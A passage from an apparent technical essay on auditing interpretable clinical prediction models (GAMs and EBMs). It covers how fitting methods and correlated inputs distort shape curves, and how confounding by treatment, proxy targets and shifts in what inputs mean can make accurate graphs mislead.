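Writing down the expected shape before seeing the graph is one remedy, and the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gives it some indirect support. The 1,000 participants estimated all the apartment prices before they saw the model, and those then shown its formula corrected its errors about as well as those not shown it. The researchers think that estimating first led people to look properly at each apartment. But they did not randomly assign anyone to skip that step, and the experiment differed from the earlier ones in other ways, such as a shorter training phase. The Münster team of 2022 had agreed in advance on reasons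 for rejection but not on expected shapes, and its members still made up explanations.

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* shows how a hospital could collect such expectations. Clinicians rated how likely various subgroups of children on ventilators were to breathe successfully without the machine. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with the one in the data and gave more weight to mismatches where the clinicians agreed with one another. An auditor could similarly ask several doctors to sketch each curve and compare their sketches with the model's curve. A difference may indicate a fault if the doctors' sketches agree, but if they don't, there is no shared medical expectation for the model to contradict.

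Adding independent reviewers is another remedy, but it helps only if their judgements agree to some extent. By the usual formula for pooled ratings, the combined verdict of twelve reviewers with an alpha of 0.01 has a reliability of only about 0.11. With an alpha of 0.3, it would be about 0.84. It is therefore better to raise agreement first. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that a specific clinical scenario would allow clearer rules for rejection, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Reviewers should also record their decisions before any discussion, because the 2022 team gave a single joint verdict and its members' agreement could not be measured. A language model could serve as an additional reader if someone has checked what it misses.

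Finally, a developer can add faulty graphs to the set and count how many the reviewers find. Kaur and colleagues planted faults to study readers, not to improve an audit, so there is no direct evidence that the practice makes reviews better. It would at least give a team a rough estimate of its detection rate, though finding five of ten planted faults is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. The estimate would also apply only to faults like the planted ones. A doctor who catches every upside-down curve may still miss a spike at the average age, so the developer should plant the kinds of fault that the hospital's records are likely to contain.

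## When does a shape come from the data and not from the fitting method?

Even a careful panel can judge only the graphs it is shown, and a different fitting program might have drawn different graphs from the same patients' data. If a curve's shape depends on which program was used, we learn nothing about patients by explaining it medically.

### Equal predictions from different curves

Suppose that two computer systems in a hospital each store a copy of the same blood test, and a developer uses both copies as inputs, x₁ and x₂. Here are three possible models:

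- 0.6x₁
- 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂
- 0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂

If two columns in a hospital's data, x₁ and x₂, always hold the same value, the models 0.6x₁, 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂ give every patient the same result. A patient with a value of 2 gets 1.2 from each. But a reader of the graphs would conclude from the first model that x₂ doesn't matter, from the second that it raises the risk, and from the third that it lowers the risk. No test on this hospital's patients can show which is right, because the predictions differ only when the columns do. If the system that records x₁ fails and stores a 0 for a patient whose x₂ is 2, the three models give 0, 0.6 and −0.6.

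The fitting method determines which version the developer sees. A method that penalises the sum of the squared coefficients produces the even split. A method that always updates the most useful input assigns the whole effect to whichever column it picks first. An EBM that updates the inputs in rotation, in tiny steps, ends up near the even split. The version with the minus sign is unlikely for exact copies but a real danger for similar inputs, such as two measures of kidney function. Chance differences between similar columns can make a large positive effect for one and a negative effect for the other fit the data slightly better.

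### Concurvity

Real inputs are rarely copies, but a curve for one input can often stand in for curves of others. Zhang and colleagues define concurvity for input i as the existence of functions h such that

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ≠ᵢ hⱼ(xⱼ)

A developer can then add any multiple Δ of hᵢ to the curve for input i, subtract the same multiple of each hⱼ from the other curves, and get almost the same predictions:

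fᵢ(xᵢ) + Δhᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ [fⱼ(xⱼ) − Δhⱼ(xⱼ)]

With the duplicated blood test, a Δ of 0.3 turns 0.6x₁ into 0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂. Centring the curves doesn't prevent this, and neither does purification, which only moves effects between heat maps and single curves.

A table of correlations between the inputs can miss a dependence between them. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ is a random number centred on zero and x₂ is its absolute value. Their correlation is zero, yet a V-shaped curve for x₁ reproduces x₂ exactly.

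The pneumonia model includes a count of each patient's diseases, with asthma among them. If all ten conditions in the count are also separate inputs, they add up to it exactly. A developer could then add 0.22 to the score for every condition and subtract 0.22 per disease from the disease-count curve without changing any prediction. Asthma lowers the log-odds by about 0.22 in the version that Lengerich and colleagues fitted, so this would make the asthma graph flat. It would not change the difference between asthma's score and those of the other conditions, or the total change in log-odds when asthma is a patient's only disease, so an auditor should read those two quantities instead.

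According to *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the movable part of a curve is an artefact of the kinds of function the software can fit and cannot be interpreted as a causal effect or even an association.

Zhang and colleagues show in a simulation how little accuracy helps. They generated seven inputs and computed the outcome from three of them:

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

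X₅ was the square of X₃ plus a little noise, so a curve for X₃ could replace the curve for X₅. Neural additive models were fitted to different sets of inputs, five times each, and compared by root-mean-square error, the typical size of a prediction error.

| Inputs in the model | Test error | Standard deviation over five fits |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.5205 | 0.0096 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ (those in the formula) | 0.5281 | 0.0123 |
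| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.5387 | 0.0092 |

The noise alone accounts for an error of 0.5. Replacing X₅ with X₃ increased the error by 0.0106, which is less than the standard deviation between fits of the correct set. Even with unlimited data, the substitution should increase the error by only about 0.0025. A developer who chose by accuracy would have kept all seven inputs and therefore seen curves for four inputs that are not in the formula.

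### Nine algorithms on ten datasets

Chang and colleagues tested the same problem by fitting nine kinds of GAM to ten real datasets with between 457 and 284,807 cases. Six of the datasets were medical, including the pneumonia data and two versions of MIMIC. To see which algorithms find the true curves, they also simulated outcomes from five known models, using the real inputs of six datasets. They scored how well each algorithm recovered the known curves, from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best, and recorded its lowest score on each dataset.

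| Algorithm | How it builds a curve | Average AUC | Average recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Small trees, inputs in rotation | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| EBM-BF | Small trees, most useful input first | 0.862 | 22.8 |
| XGB | One-cut trees from XGBoost, a popular boosting package | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| FLAM | Steps, with a penalty on each change of height | 0.864 | 53.8 |
| Spline | Polynomial pieces, joined smoothly | 0.865 | 35.1 |
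| Logistic regression | Straight line | 0.853 | 20.3 |

The four most accurate methods (EBM, XGB, splines and FLAM) differ by only 0.002 in average AUC, but they differ much more in how well they recover the known curves. On the pneumonia inputs, splines scored 3.6 for recovery and FLAM scored 64.4, although their AUCs on the real outcomes were 0.852 and 0.853. Each algorithm tended to do best when the simulated outcomes came from its own kind of curve.

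The disagreement matters most in the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The AUCs of EBM-BF, splines and FLAM on these data lie between 0.742 and 0.745. The spline model shows a strong effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, while the EBM-BF model shows almost none. For length of stay, the spline curve rises steeply and the FLAM curve is flat. An analyst could therefore say that the data contain a racial disparity, or that they don't, and support either answer with a readable model of normal accuracy.

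### How a sparse fit hides an effect

Chang and colleagues built EBM-BF for comparison, as a variant that differs from the ordinary EBM only in how it chooses the next input. The ordinary EBM takes the inputs in turn, which produces a "dense" model that spreads credit across many of them. EBM-BF always picks the input that reduces the error most, which produces a "sparse" model that relies on a few.

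Race is correlated with other inputs, such as the number of earlier offences. When EBM-BF fits earlier offences, it also captures whatever part of race's effect that input can account for, so little remains for race to explain. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes the same mechanism in ordinary boosted trees, where a different random seed can change which of two correlated inputs ranks higher without changing accuracy. The sparse model's predictions still include the effect of race, but an auditor won't see it in the race graph.

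A sparse fit can also miss an effect entirely if it applies to few people. The table compares the two EBMs on loss, a measure of prediction error.

| COMPAS defendants | Number | Loss of the sparse EBM compared with the dense one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | +0.49% |
| Black | 3,175 | +0.72% |
| White | 2,103 | −0.02% |
| Other | 343 | +1.45% |
| Asian | 31 | +6.48% |
| Native American | 11 | −2.26% |

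Removing race from the dense EBM raised the loss by 6.08% for Asian defendants and by 0.10% overall, which suggests that the sparse model did worse because it ignored race. But each test set contained 15% of the defendants, including about five Asian and one or two Native American people, so the results for both groups could easily be due to chance. Census data on income are better evidence. In those data, the sparse fit raised the loss by 19.05% for 271 people in the "Other" racial category, compared with 5.27% overall.

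The medical equivalent is a disease that affects one patient in 200. A sparse fit can leave the disease's graph flat with hardly any loss of accuracy, and an auditor would conclude that the disease doesn't affect risk.

A dense model is therefore the safer choice for finding faults, but it attributes some effect to inputs that have none and merely resemble inputs that do. It can also divide one large effect among many inputs, such as several overlapping counts of hospital stays, so that no single graph looks alarming. Chang and colleagues tested the 2021 version of the EBM, before greedy steps became part of the default, so today's software may behave differently.

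### Smooth curves and jumpy ones

The fitting method can also obscure a feature of the data, such as the drop that filled-in values cause in the MIMIC-II P/F curve. A spline has to bend sharply to follow a drop at a single value, and its fitting procedure penalises bending. Chang and colleagues also limited each curve to about 50 pieces, so one piece covers much more of the axis than the drop does. The spline therefore lowers the curve slightly across all the nearby values. This hardly affects accuracy, with an AUC of 0.828 for the spline model and 0.834 for the EBM. Trees have the opposite weakness of jumping too easily, which explains the false jumps that the EBM drew for blood pressure in the simulated data.

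Chang and colleagues, who include Caruana, one of the EBM's developers, recommend tree-based GAMs, but their ranking depends on the criteria they chose. They ranked five algorithms on six criteria and added up the ranks. The EBM had the lowest total, 12.5, and came first, just ahead of XGB with 13. Without the criterion that rewards dense models, XGB would lead with 9 to the EBM's 11.5. On the two criteria that measure how faithfully an algorithm captures patterns in the data, the EBM only tied with splines. The results support using trees to look for sudden jumps, but they support the EBM in particular less strongly.

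### Penalising curves that overlap

Siems and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity during fitting. They compute each input's contribution for every patient, take the size of the correlation between the contributions of each pair of inputs, and average over all pairs:

R = average over pairs of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

The software then minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λR, where the developer chooses λ. In a test where the outcome depended on x₁ but not on x₂, and the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the penalty usually led the model to keep x₁. When the two inputs were identical, the model kept one of them arbitrarily.

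On a standard dataset of Californian house prices, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out without the penalty and were both small with it. R fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, a factor of four, though Siems and colleagues call it almost an order of magnitude. Prediction error rose by about 10%, which is more than many developers would accept.

Zhang and colleagues objected in 2025 that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. They applied the penalty to simulated inputs with a correlation of 0.9. As λ rose, the correlation between the two contributions fell, but a nonlinear relationship remained, so a reader still could not separate their effects. Siems and colleagues' own example of a number and its absolute value has the same problem. The penalty reduced the correlation between the contributions from 0.92 to −0.03, but one contribution was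 still roughly the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence.

The penalty would not help where the overlap is real. Older patients tend to have worse kidney function, and both old age and poor kidney function may raise the risk of death. If they do, their true contributions are correlated, and the penalty pushes the model away from those contributions. It also favours one of several similar inputs, so it could hide the effects of the others, as a sparse EBM can. Developers can't apply it to an ordinary EBM, whose curves are built from trees, because it requires curves that software can adjust by gradient descent, such as those of a neural additive model. Siems and colleagues leave interaction terms for future work.

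### Looking at many good models

The alternative is to accept the ambiguity and display it. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to map this set for GAMs made of steps. Once the bins are fixed, a model is a list of heights, one per bin, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per bin. The good models form a rounded region around the best one. Zhong and colleagues approximate this region with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions, and can then draw thousands of good models from it almost instantly.

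Models drawn for MIMIC-II with a margin of 1% had an average test AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.803 for the best model. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 such models to examine a sudden dip in the P/F curve near 330. The dip appeared in 7,012 of them, and in some of the others the curve jumped upwards instead. The researchers explain that the bin at that point held only 0.012% of the patients, so its height hardly affected the loss.

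That is about three people, which is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of the dip, because a bin containing all the patients whose missing ratio was replaced by the average would hold about 14,700. Perhaps the narrow bin lies just beside the average. If so, the experiment shows that a step based on three patients is unreliable, but not that the drop for the filled-in values is. Good models could hardly disagree about the direction of a drop that involves thousands of patients.

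Some shapes appear across the set of good models. In a dataset of 768 women, some of whom had diabetes, blood glucose was the most important input throughout the set, and its curve rose almost steadily even in the models that used it least and most. For blood pressure, the best model's curve had a jump near 60. Another good model's curve fell steadily, so the data don't require the jump. But when the researchers removed the jump by raising the part of the curve to its left, the resulting model was no longer in the set, and the nearest good model still had a small jump.

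The proportion of models with a given shape depends on the margin, the bins and the penalties, so it is not the probability that the shape is real. The same 1% margin also applies to 768 patients and to 24,508, although the larger dataset can rule out much smaller differences. The method covers only single-input curves. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless think that giving experts several models is the best compromise. A panel that needed four hours to review one model of 85 graphs could not read a hundred such models, so drawing the range of good curves on each graph would be more practical.

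### Confidence intervals for a curve

Fang and colleagues address a narrower problem, which is how much a curve would change if someone collected new data and fitted the model again. Their modified EBM takes a running average of its trees instead of adding them up. As the trees accumulate, the height of a curve at each value settles at a weighted sum of the training outcomes, r₁y₁ + … + rₙyₙ. If each outcome contains random noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the height is

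σ√(r₁² + … + rₙ²)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, after a rescaling that some versions of the method need.

In simulations with 1,000 cases and between 5 and 20 inputs, intervals from this method contained their target about 95% of the time, the intended rate. Intervals from refitting an ordinary EBM to resampled data did so only 29% to 51% of the time. These figures are for the whole prediction, not for single curves, and the comparison is probably unfair to resampling. The published prediction errors look as if the outcomes contained noise of about 0.5, and the low figures match how often resampling intervals would contain such a noisy outcome. Those intervals are meant to contain the average outcome, without the noise. On the same numbers, they would have contained it roughly 80% to 90% of the time, which is still too low but much closer to 95%. The new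 intervals were five to seven times as wide as the resampling intervals, and the modified EBM predicted less accurately than the ordinary one.

The method can't yet be used on a model that predicts death or readmission, because its theory requires a continuous outcome with the same amount of noise for every patient. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes for later work. The theory also assumes that the true model is a sum of single-input curves, and they have not extended it to interaction terms that share an input with other terms.

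It also assumes that the curves have no sudden jumps, which excludes the spikes and treatment thresholds that auditors look for. One simulated curve did have a jump, and overall coverage was still adequate, but that doesn't show that the interval at the jump was right.

Concurvity also limits the method. The proof for one version assumes the inputs don't overlap at all. The proof for another allows some overlap between any two inputs, but the limit shrinks as inputs are added. With 46 inputs it would be about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blood urea and creatinine would surely exceed it. The method may still work beyond that limit, since it did well on correlated simulated data, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Each interval also covers only one point on a curve, so if an auditor checks ten points on each of 46 curves, about 23 of the 460 intervals will miss the true value by chance.

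### Conditions for relying on a curve

None of these methods shows conclusively whether a shape in a clinical EBM comes from the data or the fitting method, so a reviewer has to test the particular rise, drop or flat stretch that matters.

A shape can come from the data only if enough patients have the values concerned and enough of those patients had the outcome. By the rough formula for tails, about 900 patients must have the condition for an effect of −0.22 to be twice its standard error when the risk is 10%.

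The shape should also reappear when the model is refitted to resampled data. Counting how often the drop or rise reappears is better than looking only at the width of the error bars, and two separate halves of the data are a stricter test than overlapping samples. But resampling tests only whether the shape depends on these particular patients. If the data contained two copies of a blood test, an EBM would split the effect evenly between them in every sample, so the error bars would be narrow even though the split is arbitrary. When Zhong and colleagues refitted EBMs and logistic regressions to random subsets, the resulting models were too similar to represent the full range of good models.

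A different algorithm can reveal such habits if it can draw the shape in question. A spline is a fair check on a gradual trend found by trees, but its failure to show a spike is not evidence against the spike. FLAM or a different tree method would be a better check there. Agreement between methods is only moderate evidence that a shape comes from the data. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) points out that when inputs are strongly correlated, several methods may agree because they all prefer smooth curves. When two methods disagree where data are plentiful, unfinished fitting is worth ruling out. The paper claims that at least one of the methods has not finished fitting in that case, but this is wrong for strongly correlated inputs, since two finished fits can divide the credit between them differently. *Diurnal Temperature Range is a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease Death* mentions a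 case in health research where the default settings of a widely used GAM program could make it stop fitting too early, biasing both the estimates and their standard errors.

Finally, the reviewer should remove correlated inputs and fit the model again. A developer can find them by trying to predict the input in question from all the others, which also detects relationships that a table of correlations misses. If the model was 0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂, refitting without x₁ gives 0.6x₂, and x₂ no longer appears protective. A curve that keeps its shape is much safer to interpret, but one that changes may still have been right, because the removed input may have had an effect of its own. Without age in the model, for example, the curve for any disease of old age will absorb some of age's effect. When a curve changes, the reviewer should add up the contributions of the related inputs for realistic patients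 and judge the total.

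## How can a correctly drawn graph still mislead?

A curve can pass every check for fitting artefacts and still lead to a wrong decision about a patient. If the curve is based on thousands of patients, reappears in fresh samples, and several algorithms produce it, then it accurately describes how often such patients died under the care they received. But a doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know how often such patients would die with it and without it.

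### Confounding by treatment

Asthma is the standard example, and invented numbers show how the distortion arises. Suppose that pneumonia patients with asthma die at a rate of 20% without intensive care and 5% with it, and that 95% of them receive it. All other patients die at a rate of 10%. The death rate for asthmatics in the hospital's records is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%

The asthmatics' risk of 5.75% corresponds to log-odds of −2.80, and the other patients' risk of 10% to −2.20. The graph therefore shows asthma lowering the log-odds by 0.60, which correctly describes the records. But without intensive care, the asthmatics' log-odds would be −1.39, or 0.81 higher than the other patients'.

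Suppose the hospital now sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. This sends the asthmatics home and keeps the other patients. Under the old care, about 58 of every 1,000 asthmatics died. If being at home is no better than being in hospital without intensive care, 200 of every 1,000 would die at home.

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer with 10,000 asthmatic pneumonia patients should expect 575 deaths as long as their care stays the same. A model with the graph "corrected" to +0.81 would predict 2,000 deaths. But if the insurer used the forecast to decide which hospital stays to pay for, it would be making a treatment decision, and the original graph would become dangerous.

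The records would give only a rough estimate of the 20% risk of death without intensive care, because only 50 of the 1,000 asthmatics went without it and about 10 of them died. The estimate would probably also be too low, because doctors are most likely to withhold intensive care from patients who look well. If the hospital sent every asthmatic to intensive care, the records would include no one who went without it. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that if a hospital gives aspirin to every patient with certain heart diseases, its records can never show the risk without aspirin.

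### When treatment weakens a risk without reversing it

A reviewer would catch the asthma graph because it points the wrong way. Whether it does so depends on how many patients receive the treatment. If a share t of them receives it, and their risk is r₁ with treatment and r₀ without, the recorded death rate is

t · r₁ + (1 − t) · r₀

The table keeps the asthmatics' risks at 5% and 20% and changes only the share who go to intensive care.

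| Asthmatics in intensive care | Recorded death rate | Asthma's effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | +0.81 |
| 60% | 11% | +0.11 |
| Two thirds | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 8% | −0.25 |
| 95% | 5.75% | −0.60 |
| All | 5% | −0.75 |

The disease and the treatment each have the same effect in every row. At 60%, the graph shows asthma raising the risk slightly, as a doctor would expect, so the reviewer passes it. At two thirds, the graph is flat, and a reader would conclude that asthma doesn't matter.

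For some conditions, the graph shows the correct direction of risk however many patients receive treatment. Suppose 30% of patients with heart failure die without intensive care and 15% die with it, compared with 10% of other patients. If 90% of the patients with heart failure receive intensive care, their recorded death rate is 16.5%, and the graph shows heart failure adding 0.58 to the log-odds of death. If none received it, the graph would show an increase of 1.35. If all did, it would still show an increase of 0.46, because their death rate of 15% is higher than the other patients' 10%.

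If the hospital then reserves its intensive care beds for patients with a predicted risk above 20%, a typical heart failure patient no longer gets one, and deaths rise from 165 to 300 per 1,000. The increase is nearly as large as in the asthma example, even though any cardiologist would approve the curve that caused it.

Writing down the expected shape in advance doesn't help here, because +0.58 matches the expectation that heart failure raises risk. The reviewer would need to know how large the effect should be without treatment. Doctors may not know that, since most of the patients they have seen were treated too.

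Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe the same problem in QRISK3, a model that British doctors use when deciding who should start statins to prevent heart disease and strokes. Its developers ignored the statins that people began taking during the ten years of follow-up. A person may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people soon started treatment. The curve for cholesterol would presumably still rise, but less steeply than if nobody took statins. Van Geloven and colleagues don't estimate how many people this affects.

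### Adding the treatment as an input

Adding an input for who received the treatment doesn't fix the problem when doctors give the treatment mainly to the patients they are most worried about.

PREDICT, a New Zealand model developed from the records of more than 400,000 people, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes drugs to lower it. Her predicted risk was 11%. When they changed only the drug entry, to say that she took none, her predicted risk fell to 8%. Someone who interpreted this difference, about 0.35 in log-odds, as the effect of the drugs would tell her to stop taking them. Van Geloven and colleagues think the likely cause is earlier high blood pressure, which leads to both a prescription and heart disease but is not included in the model.

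Fitting the model only to untreated people would not solve this. It would give the same woman a risk of about 8%, because the people who went without the drugs were healthier to begin with. Developers often restrict their data to one treatment group. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 prediction studies on ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 stated that their main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

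The pneumonia example also has a timing problem, because when a patient arrives at the hospital, nobody knows yet whether they will go to intensive care. A doctor who enters "no" to see what would happen if the patient went home wants to know the effect of that decision, but the model's prediction reflects only what happened to the unusual few who did not go to intensive care.

### Why one model's curves are not all effects

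Readers can misinterpret a graph even when its input is something no doctor controls, such as age. Medical papers often list the adjusted result for every variable in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading all these results as the same kind of effect. Shape functions plot similar adjusted results, so the warning applies to them too.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both infection and stroke, so the model includes them. If there are no other common causes, the coefficient for HIV estimates the whole effect of infection. But the coefficient for smoking leaves out any harm that smoking does by making infection more likely, because the model compares smokers and non-smokers who have the same HIV status. The coefficient for age likewise leaves out any effect that age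 has through smoking and HIV.

A graph can leave out an input's entire effect if that effect runs through another input in the model. Suppose half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers have lung disease, and that 20% of people with lung disease die, compared with 5% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. Then 12.5% of smokers and 6.5% of non-smokers die, a difference of 0.72 in log-odds. In a GAM with both inputs, the graph for smoking would be flat, because smokers have the same risk as non-smokers with the same lung disease status. In a GAM without lung disease, the graph would rise by 0.72. Both graphs are correct, but a patient who saw the first might wrongly conclude that never taking up smoking would make no difference to their risk.

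An unmeasured cause can make coefficients even more misleading. Suppose nobody recorded stress, which leads to both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient in the stroke study is still valid as long as stress affects infection only through smoking, but the smoking coefficient is not, because it includes some of the effect of stress. Less obviously, the age coefficient is also wrong. If young people rarely smoke, a young smoker is more likely than an old one to be under stress. Comparing young and old smokers therefore also means comparing people with different amounts of stress, and the age curve includes some of the effect of that difference.

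Both mechanisms may have been at work in a study of COVID-19 deaths that van Geloven and colleagues discuss. Its model, which used the records of more than 17 million British adults, gave current smokers a lower risk of death than non-smokers. The researchers warned against reading this as an effect of smoking, but policymakers at first did so anyway, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so the graph for smoking would leave out the harm smoking does by causing that disease. Also, non-smokers with respiratory disease are more likely than smokers with it to have a genetic weakness that is itself dangerous, which makes the smokers look safer by comparison.

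Readers can misread heat maps in the same way. In the stroke example, HIV might raise the risk more among smokers than among non-smokers. Westreich and Greenland show that this difference could be real and still come entirely from an unmeasured factor that is more common among smokers. In that case, giving up smoking would not reduce HIV's effect on stroke risk.

The usual advice is to fit a separate model for each effect of interest. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model adjusts every variable for the same set of others, although the right set differs between variables. An auditor of the pneumonia model might need 46 models, each with its own assumptions about what causes what. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their graphs as evidence of causation.

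### A believable graph of the wrong outcome

So far the model has at least predicted the outcome that matters. If it predicts something else, every graph can look right.

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex illnesses who should receive extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used algorithm. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the health systems treated high cost as a sign of great need.

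According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients to compare how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. The Black patients were considerably sicker. Among patients with very high scores, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than the white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

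The algorithm predicted costs accurately, but Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

Inspecting a GAM's graphs might not reveal that the model uses a poor proxy for illness. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but a health system spends $10,000 a year on a patient with four chronic conditions from the first group and $7,000 on a similar patient from the second. In a GAM that predicts cost, one curve would rise with the number of conditions and another with last year's spending, and a clinician would approve both. If group membership is not an input, no graph shows the difference between the groups. If it is an input, its graph correctly shows that the second group costs less. The only clue to the problem is the label on the vertical axis, which shows that the model predicts cost rather than illness.

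The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced the bias 86% by one measure, although Healthcare Dive puts the reduction at 84%.

The case shows that a model can predict its target well and still do great damage if the target is wrong. It doesn't show that reviewers overlooked anything, because the algorithm was a proprietary product, not a GAM with graphs for clinicians to read. Obermeyer and colleagues found the damage by comparing the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of illness. An auditor could do the same with a GAM, and reading the curves more carefully would not be a substitute.

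### Inputs that change their meaning

A graph that is right at one hospital can be wrong at another if a column with the same name contains something different. For example, the pneumonia model's curve for blood urea uses the American unit, milligrams of urea nitrogen per decilitre, and shows low risk below 30 and higher risk from 50 upwards. British laboratories report urea in millimoles per litre, so an American reading of 50 would be about 18. If a British hospital entered its results unconverted, the model would place this patient in the low-risk range. Nobody would notice the error from the number alone, because 18 is a healthy value on the American scale.

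A count can also mean different things at different hospitals. The pneumonia model's disease count covers ten conditions, and Caruana and colleagues report that predicted risk rises slowly from one to three diseases and sharply above six. If another hospital's software counted every diagnosis on file, including hay fever and an old fracture, a patient's count could go from two to eight without the patient being any sicker.

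Two hospitals may record asthma in the same way but treat it differently. Suppose a hospital that sends 60% of its asthmatics to intensive care adopts the graph from the hospital that sends 95%. By the earlier table, 11% of the adopting hospital's asthmatics die, but the model predicts 5.75% because nearly all the asthmatics in its training data received intensive care.

An input may also be the output of another model that nobody can read. The pneumonia model's inputs include findings from chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. A hospital today might get these from a neural network. The GAM's graph would show how much each finding adds to the log-odds, but an auditor would not know what in the image had produced the finding. If the supplier updated the network, the finding could start to mean something else while the graph stayed the same.

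A fault can also hide inside such an input. Suppose that a developer gives the GAM a risk score from a neural network trained on similar records, and that the network subtracts 0.60 for asthma. If the GAM adds the network's log-odds in full, its own graph for asthma can be flat, because the score already includes the subtraction. The risk score's curve rises, as it should, so the auditor sees nothing wrong in either graph. For an asthmatic whom the hospital might send home, the right figure in the earlier example is +0.81, so the patient's log-odds are 1.41 too low for that decision. To find the fault, someone would have to switch asthma on and off in the network's input and compare the scores. It is unclear how often clinical GAMs contain such inputs.

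### Accurate models that harm patients

Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, the model can harm patients while its test results improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for people in the last stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients it helped most.

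The following numbers are invented. Half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy does nothing for the other half.

| | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, all | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 40% | 70% | 55% | 0.65 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 20% | 70% | 45% | 0.75 |

The AUC rises because the policy has made the two groups' outcomes more different, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. An auditor who had read the model beforehand would have seen survival falling as tumour growth increased, which is true and medically sensible. But the decision depends on who would benefit, and the auditor cannot infer that from a graph of who is likely to die.

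Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose nobody receives a certain drug, and half the patients have a 30% risk of death and the other half 10%. The hospital then uses the model to give the drug to the high-risk half, which cuts their risk to 15%. Overall deaths fall from 20% to 12.5%, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

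Checking calibration gives more warning in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% of them now survive. But good calibration after deployment does not show that the model has helped. If the predictions were right both before and after the hospital began using the model, each group's outcomes have stayed the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in this case either the hospital did not change a group's treatment or the change made no difference, so the model has not improved any treatment decision.

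The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a simple situation, with one yes-or-no input, one yes-or-no treatment, and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and it is not clear how often harm would go unnoticed there. But they also found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 in simulations, even with effects of ordinary size.

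### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to specify which treatment a prediction assumes. The model would then estimate, for example, a patient's risk if she does not start the drug. Statisticians call this prediction under intervention.

In the most recent example, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied several such models to the records of 4 million British patients. It notes that prediction models commonly give blood-pressure drugs a coefficient with the opposite sign to their real effect, as PREDICT does. One existing solution is to fix the coefficient at its causal value, taken for instance from randomised trials. This works the first time a doctor uses the model but can go wrong at the next visit.

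Suppose a patient has a systolic pressure of 140 and log-odds of −2.00, which is a risk of 11.9%. The drug lowers the pressure to 130, and trials show that it lowers the log-odds by 0.20, entirely through the change in pressure. The model correctly predicts −2.20 with the drug, a risk of 10.0%. At the next visit the doctor enters the new pressure and the fact that the patient takes the drug. The pressure curve subtracts 0.20 and the drug term subtracts another 0.20, which gives −2.40 and a risk of 8.3%. Each term is correct on its own, and an auditor could check each against good evidence, but together they count the benefit twice.

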